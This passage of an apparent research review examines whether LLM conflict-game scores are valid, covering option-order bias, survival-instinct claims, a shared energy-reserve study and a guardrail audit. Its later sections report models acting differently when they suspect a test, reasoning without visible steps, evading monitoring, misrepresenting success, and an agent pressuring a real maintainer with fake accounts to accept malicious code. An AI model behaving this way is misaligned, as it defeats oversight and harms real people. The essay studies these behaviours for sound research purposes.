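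Both sets predict an attack in every game with a known end, so the 100% rate doesn't distinguish between them. The timing is more informative, since 60 of the 80 games had an attack in the first period and only one had its first attack in the last. The agents may have assumed that peace was worth little compared with attacking alone, or that the game had just one payoff at the end. The prompt doesn't specify which is correct.

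Some of the agents' explanations also depend on this missing information. Claude Sonnet weighed "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" against one successful attack, which makes sense if payoffs accumulate. Chupilkin found that the three changes to the game affected the models in consistent directions, but did not test a version with numerical payoffs. Running the game with both sets of numbers above would show whether the models' attack rates depend on the payoffs they assume.

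### Option order and action labels

Models often react to renaming two actions or changing their order, even though these changes leave the game the same under the strict definition that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use, which requires identical payoffs.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether the order and labels of the options affect models' choices in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The actions were labelled with letters, and each letter appeared equally often in each position and for each action, so a model with no bias would choose the first option 50% of the time. Gemma 4 31B chose it 78.4% of the time and Qwen3.8 27B 58.7%. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it 49.9% of the time but strongly preferred some letters to others, a bias that a test of order alone would have missed.

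In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models favored the option labeled A even when the researchers listed B first.

The label A always means cooperate in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* and always means defect in the scaling study, so a model that favors A would look more cooperative in the first study than in the second. The first paper acknowledges that it did not test other labels or orders.

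Affonso reduced the problem by drawing one of six pairs of letters for each trial and shuffling the order of the options in every round. As in the nuclear benchmark, shuffling does not remove a model's preference for a position. A model that always chose the first option would cooperate about 50% of the time, which could look like a balanced strategy. Reporting the cooperation rate separately for each order would distinguish the two.

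None of these studies compares a payoff table with the same payoffs written as sentences. The layout tests in the previous section changed the persona and the game history instead. A researcher could combine two layouts, two sets of labels, two option orders and three scales to make 24 versions of one game. Ten runs of each version, or 240 runs per model, would show whether, for example, a model responds to the scale only when the payoffs are in a table.

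## Do the scores measure what they are named after?

A result can hold under every change of wording and payoffs and still have a misleading name. If a model attacks its neighbors in every version of a game, its attack rate is reliable, but the rate might reflect aggression, skill at the game or obedience to the prompt. A construct is a quality, such as aggression, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from behavior. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests on people.

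### Four tests for a score

| Test | What it requires of a score called "aggression" |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The score counts the main hostile acts that the setting allows and leaves out acts that are not hostile |
| Agreement | Models that score high also score high on other measures of aggression |
| Distinctness | The score doesn't simply rank models by something else, such as skill |
| Prediction | Models that score high also act more aggressively elsewhere |

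Psychologists call these content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. The crime count in Emergence World, for example, did not fully cover bad behavior because it left out deception.

Cooperation rates often don't distinguish being cooperative from being good at working out what serves one's own interests. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, tell each model to maximize its own points, in games with added rules that can make cooperating earn more points. A model that cooperates in these games may be doing so for either reason. Comparing cooperation rates with scores on a general ability test could help separate the two, but only with far more models than the four used for Pechon-Elkins and Chun's withdrawn correlation.

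A cooperation rate close to the human average also doesn't establish that models play the way people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Qwen 2.5 models a ten-round public goods game that people had already played. People started by contributing about half of their tokens and then gave less and less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and they didn't drop in the last round even when the prompt announced it. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical level of cooperation for this kind of game and don't revise it as they play. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found that cooperation in groups of LLM agents fell early and then leveled off, as it does in human groups, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people.

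### Does attacking show a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks by starving agents as evidence of "genuine survival instincts." The prompt contained no instruction to stay alive, yet the agents looked for food and reproduced, and some killed for energy or avoided the poison on the way to the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival reasoning from the many examples of it in human writing, but they leave open whether the behavior reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

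The concept of survival behavior is so broad that few results could contradict it. It includes killing for energy as self-preservation, giving energy away as concern for the group, and having offspring as another survival strategy. But starving Claude 3.5 Haiku agents that gave energy away were shortening their own lives. In a test with plentiful food, GPT-4o-mini agents mostly reproduced when they had little more than the 150 units of energy that reproduction used up, which left them with almost none.

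A narrower claim, that some models try to keep themselves alive, is easier to test. If it's true, models whose agents attacked more often when starving should also have agents that avoided the poison more often. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two rates is −0.01. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, so these data don't show whether the two behaviors are related.

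GPT-4o-mini agents completed the poison task only half of the time even when the route was safe, so some of their failures with poison may come from poor navigation. The prompt also warned that an agent that stepped on poison would "die soon," so an agent could turn back because it didn't expect to reach the treasure alive.

Role-play could also explain the attacks. The prompt describes a creature that will die without energy and asks for its thoughts and feelings, and in fiction such characters often fight. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks were not just strategic play, because they became rarer when the prompt called the situation a simulation game. Six trials per condition are too few to establish that drop. If the drop is real, it counts against strategic play, but role-play would produce it too, because the added sentence changes the role from a starving creature to someone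 playing a game.

Agents may also have followed cues in the list of actions. The prompt lists attacking as an option that provides energy, and it includes a line for naming a target in every reply. Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" in preliminary runs and saw similar behavior. The word "kill" therefore probably didn't cause the attacks, but all three versions still listed attacking as an option. The list can't be the whole explanation, since most of the models never attacked.

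Finally, attacking may be sensible play. The prompt mentions no downside to attacking, and the only way to lose that it describes is running out of energy. A model that treats the situation as a puzzle could conclude that the aim is to last as long as possible, even if it has no drive to survive.

New experiments could help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the starvation trial | Result that would support it |
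|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Describe the same rules without life, death or feelings | Attacks become rare |
| Cues in the action list | Keep the attack option, but state that it provides no energy | Attacks continue |
| Sensible play | Tell each agent that its only goal is to keep the other one alive | Attacks stop |
| Survival instinct | Make each of these changes separately | Attacks stop only when they provide no energy |

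### Does a drained reserve show greed?

Agents can use up a shared resource by miscalculating, which looks like greed. This seems to explain some of the overfishing in GovSim. *Draining the Energy Commons*, a July 2026 paper, uses better controls to examine whether overuse comes from greed or miscalculation.

Four copies of one model each manage a household that produces spare electricity by day and needs electricity at night. Each household is 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short per night, or 11 kWh for the group. It can draw on a shared reserve, cut its own use or fall back on the public grid. With S kWh in a reserve that can hold K, the amount that flows back in each day is:

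$$\text{refill} = rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

The refill is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers made the resource plentiful or scarce by changing only the refill rate r.

The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasts. It also warns that heavy use can reduce what the reserve provides to everyone later. Agents can't talk to one another or see what the others took, and they don't know that there are 24 rounds.

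The main score is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a share of that level. The gap is 0 if the reserve is at least half full at the end of every night and 1 if the reserve is always empty. The table gives averages over ten runs per model and condition, except in the last two rows, which give calculated results for households that care only about themselves.

| | Plentiful | Refill matches need | Scarce | Scarcer |
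|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible refill | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish and patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish and less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The conditions without scarcity serve as controls. Agents in them had the same prompt and options but left the reserve intact, so the instructions alone don't make agents drain it. Groups also drained a fast-refilling reserve when the researchers raised demand to match, so slow recovery isn't the cause either.

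The calculated rows show that selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. The patient households value electricity ten rounds from now at 60% of its current value, and the less patient ones at 35%. Both kinds care only about themselves, but the patient ones preserve the reserve because they will need it later.

Draining the reserve did not benefit the agents either. In the scarcest condition, more than 93% of the electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run, after they had drained the reserve. Ignoring wear on the reserve, they could have prevented this if each household had saved a little under half a kWh of the 10 it used, because the group needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could replace 9.17.

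These results don't rule out greed, because a greedy agent that thinks only about tonight would also drain the reserve. *Draining the Energy Commons* calls the result a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices led to harm that the group could have avoided. This term describes the outcome correctly but doesn't identify the cause. The paper acknowledges that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, and failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

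Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 when the researchers set it to reason more, so planning seems to have been part of its problem. The same change made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. All 180 runs had four agents, so a useful next test would give a single agent its own reserve, a quarter of the size. If the agent drained that too, the problem would lie in its planning, since it would have nobody to exploit or coordinate with.

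### Did the safeguard work, and did the agents play their roles?

Researchers also use simulated conflicts to test safeguards. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (September 2026), Zhu and Chang audited their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which the same small Qwen2.5 model played both buyer and seller. They had added two rules: one blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras such as breakfast or a view into the basic package.

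They measured welfare, which is the package's value to the buyer minus both its cost to the seller and the value of the buyer's best alternative. The price doesn't affect welfare, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If a guest values a room at $200 and it costs the hotel $120, the two gain $80 in total whether the guest pays $130 or $190.

At first the rules seemed to raise welfare for all three sizes of the model. But the software had also given the sellers a better way to make offers when the rules applied. They could list extras separately and let the buyer choose, while sellers without the rules had to offer a single package. The result changed when Zhu and Chang used the same format for everyone:

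| Model size (parameters) | Welfare gain, different formats | Welfare gain, same format | 95% interval, same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Some of the gain that remained for the largest model was probably luck. The four buyers with the largest gains averaged 229. When Zhu and Chang ran those negotiations three more times, the average fell to 37.6, and its interval included zero.

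They also checked whether the seller acted as its role required. It made an average profit of 25.8 when the prompt stressed compliance and 57.5 when the prompt called it self-interested. A third prompt put it under more pressure to make money, but its profit fell to 33.8, even though it asked more prying questions. The check covered only three buyers with two negotiations each, so it doesn't establish whether the model played a self-interested seller.

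Zhu and Chang used two scripted sellers to show why the role matters. One always chose the most profitable offer, which already contained the most efficient package, so the rules lowered welfare by 24.5. The other made buyers take extras that cost more than they were worth, and the rules raised welfare by 18.7. Buyers gained 44 in both cases, so measuring only their gains would have made the rules look successful with either seller.

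Zhu and Chang classify their original result as invalid because the offer formats differed. They classify the corrected result as inconclusive and do not conclude that the rules fail. Their study used one family of small models, but the checks apply to any experiment that assigns roles. For example, the Qwen and Grok agents that cooperated more when told they were selfish would be a poor guide to how selfish agents behave.

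### Models that suspect a test

A model may also change its behavior because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report.

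The report's findings also make a model's written reasoning a weaker guide to its motives. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no steps when it solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Planning to defect in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma takes much less thought, so a model could do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

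Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in a safety test run at OpenAI with their behavior in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether coding agents respected warnings. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

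The models' results depended on what they thought the test was for. Infobae reports that they succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose changed their results substantially, in opposite directions.

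In other tests, models behaved better when they were more aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when researchers increased it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. Because the effect varies in direction and size, a developer has to measure it for each model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how suspicion of a test changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, only how often it influenced the model's choices.

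Conflict games are especially easy to recognize as tests because the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks. A model might infer that the researcher wants to see kindness or clever strategy. To check this, researchers could run the same game with a sentence saying it tests cooperativeness, with one saying it tests strategic skill, and with neither. If the cooperation rate changes a lot across these versions, it partly measures the model's inference about what the researcher wants.

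### Do game scores predict behavior elsewhere?

Researchers could directly test whether scores in a conflict game predict behavior in realistic work by scoring many models in the game and then comparing those scores with how the same models behave in such work. No published study seems to have done this, so it is still unclear whether a model that overfishes a simulated lake is more likely to take too much of a computing budget shared with other agents.

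The study by Hsu and Arnesen comes closest, although it doesn't involve games. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, even though all of them did worse in the test than in practice. A test can therefore give the wrong rate and still help to rank models. But Hsu and Arnesen had only six models, and they compared coding tasks with other coding tasks, which are much more alike than a fishing game and real work.

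Researchers can compare game scores with real behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. Because these rates are so low, distinguishing a model that shows one of these behaviors in 2% of sessions from one that shows it in 4% takes about 1,140 sessions per model, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The number of models also matters, because with only eight, a correlation between game scores and real behavior would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

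Most coding sessions don't involve a conflict between agents, so a better comparison would use records of agents that compete for something. OpenAI already has different models continue from the same point in real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers could do the same with records of agents that share a budget. A model might still notice that its tools' responses are artificial and change its behavior.

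### How much to claim

Without evidence that a score predicts behaviour in other settings, there is a good case for limiting claims to the setting tested. It is accurate to say that groups of three models drained a simulated reserve when it refilled too slowly, whether the cause was greed, poor planning or something else. Calling a behaviour a "survival instinct" implies that the model would also resist being switched off, which Masumori and Ikegami did not test. A wrong name can also lead to the wrong remedy. Penalties might restrain greedy agents, but agents that can't work out how much they can safely take need better information.

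However, an agent that controls real equipment while playing a desperate survivor could do the same damage as one with a genuine survival instinct. A model may also do harm even when it knows that the consequences are real. In July 2026, agents in AISI hacking tests acted against real people and organizations. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how Claude Mythos targeted a real software project that it had mistaken for part of its test. It wavered over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that the consequences were genuine, and continued. It used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. These attempts failed, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, and AISI had not seen such behavior before.

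That incident weakens the argument that researchers can dismiss bad behavior because the model thought it was in a test, though it came from a hacking test and so doesn't show that games predict anything. Group experiments can also reveal problems that tests of a single agent miss. In the energy study, each request for electricity looked harmless alone, and only the whole run showed the damage.

But bad results should carry more weight than good ones. If agents attack or drain a reserve in a game, the failure is possible, which is reason enough to test the same model in a more realistic setting. Good behavior in the game doesn't remove the need for that test, because a different prompt might still produce the failure.
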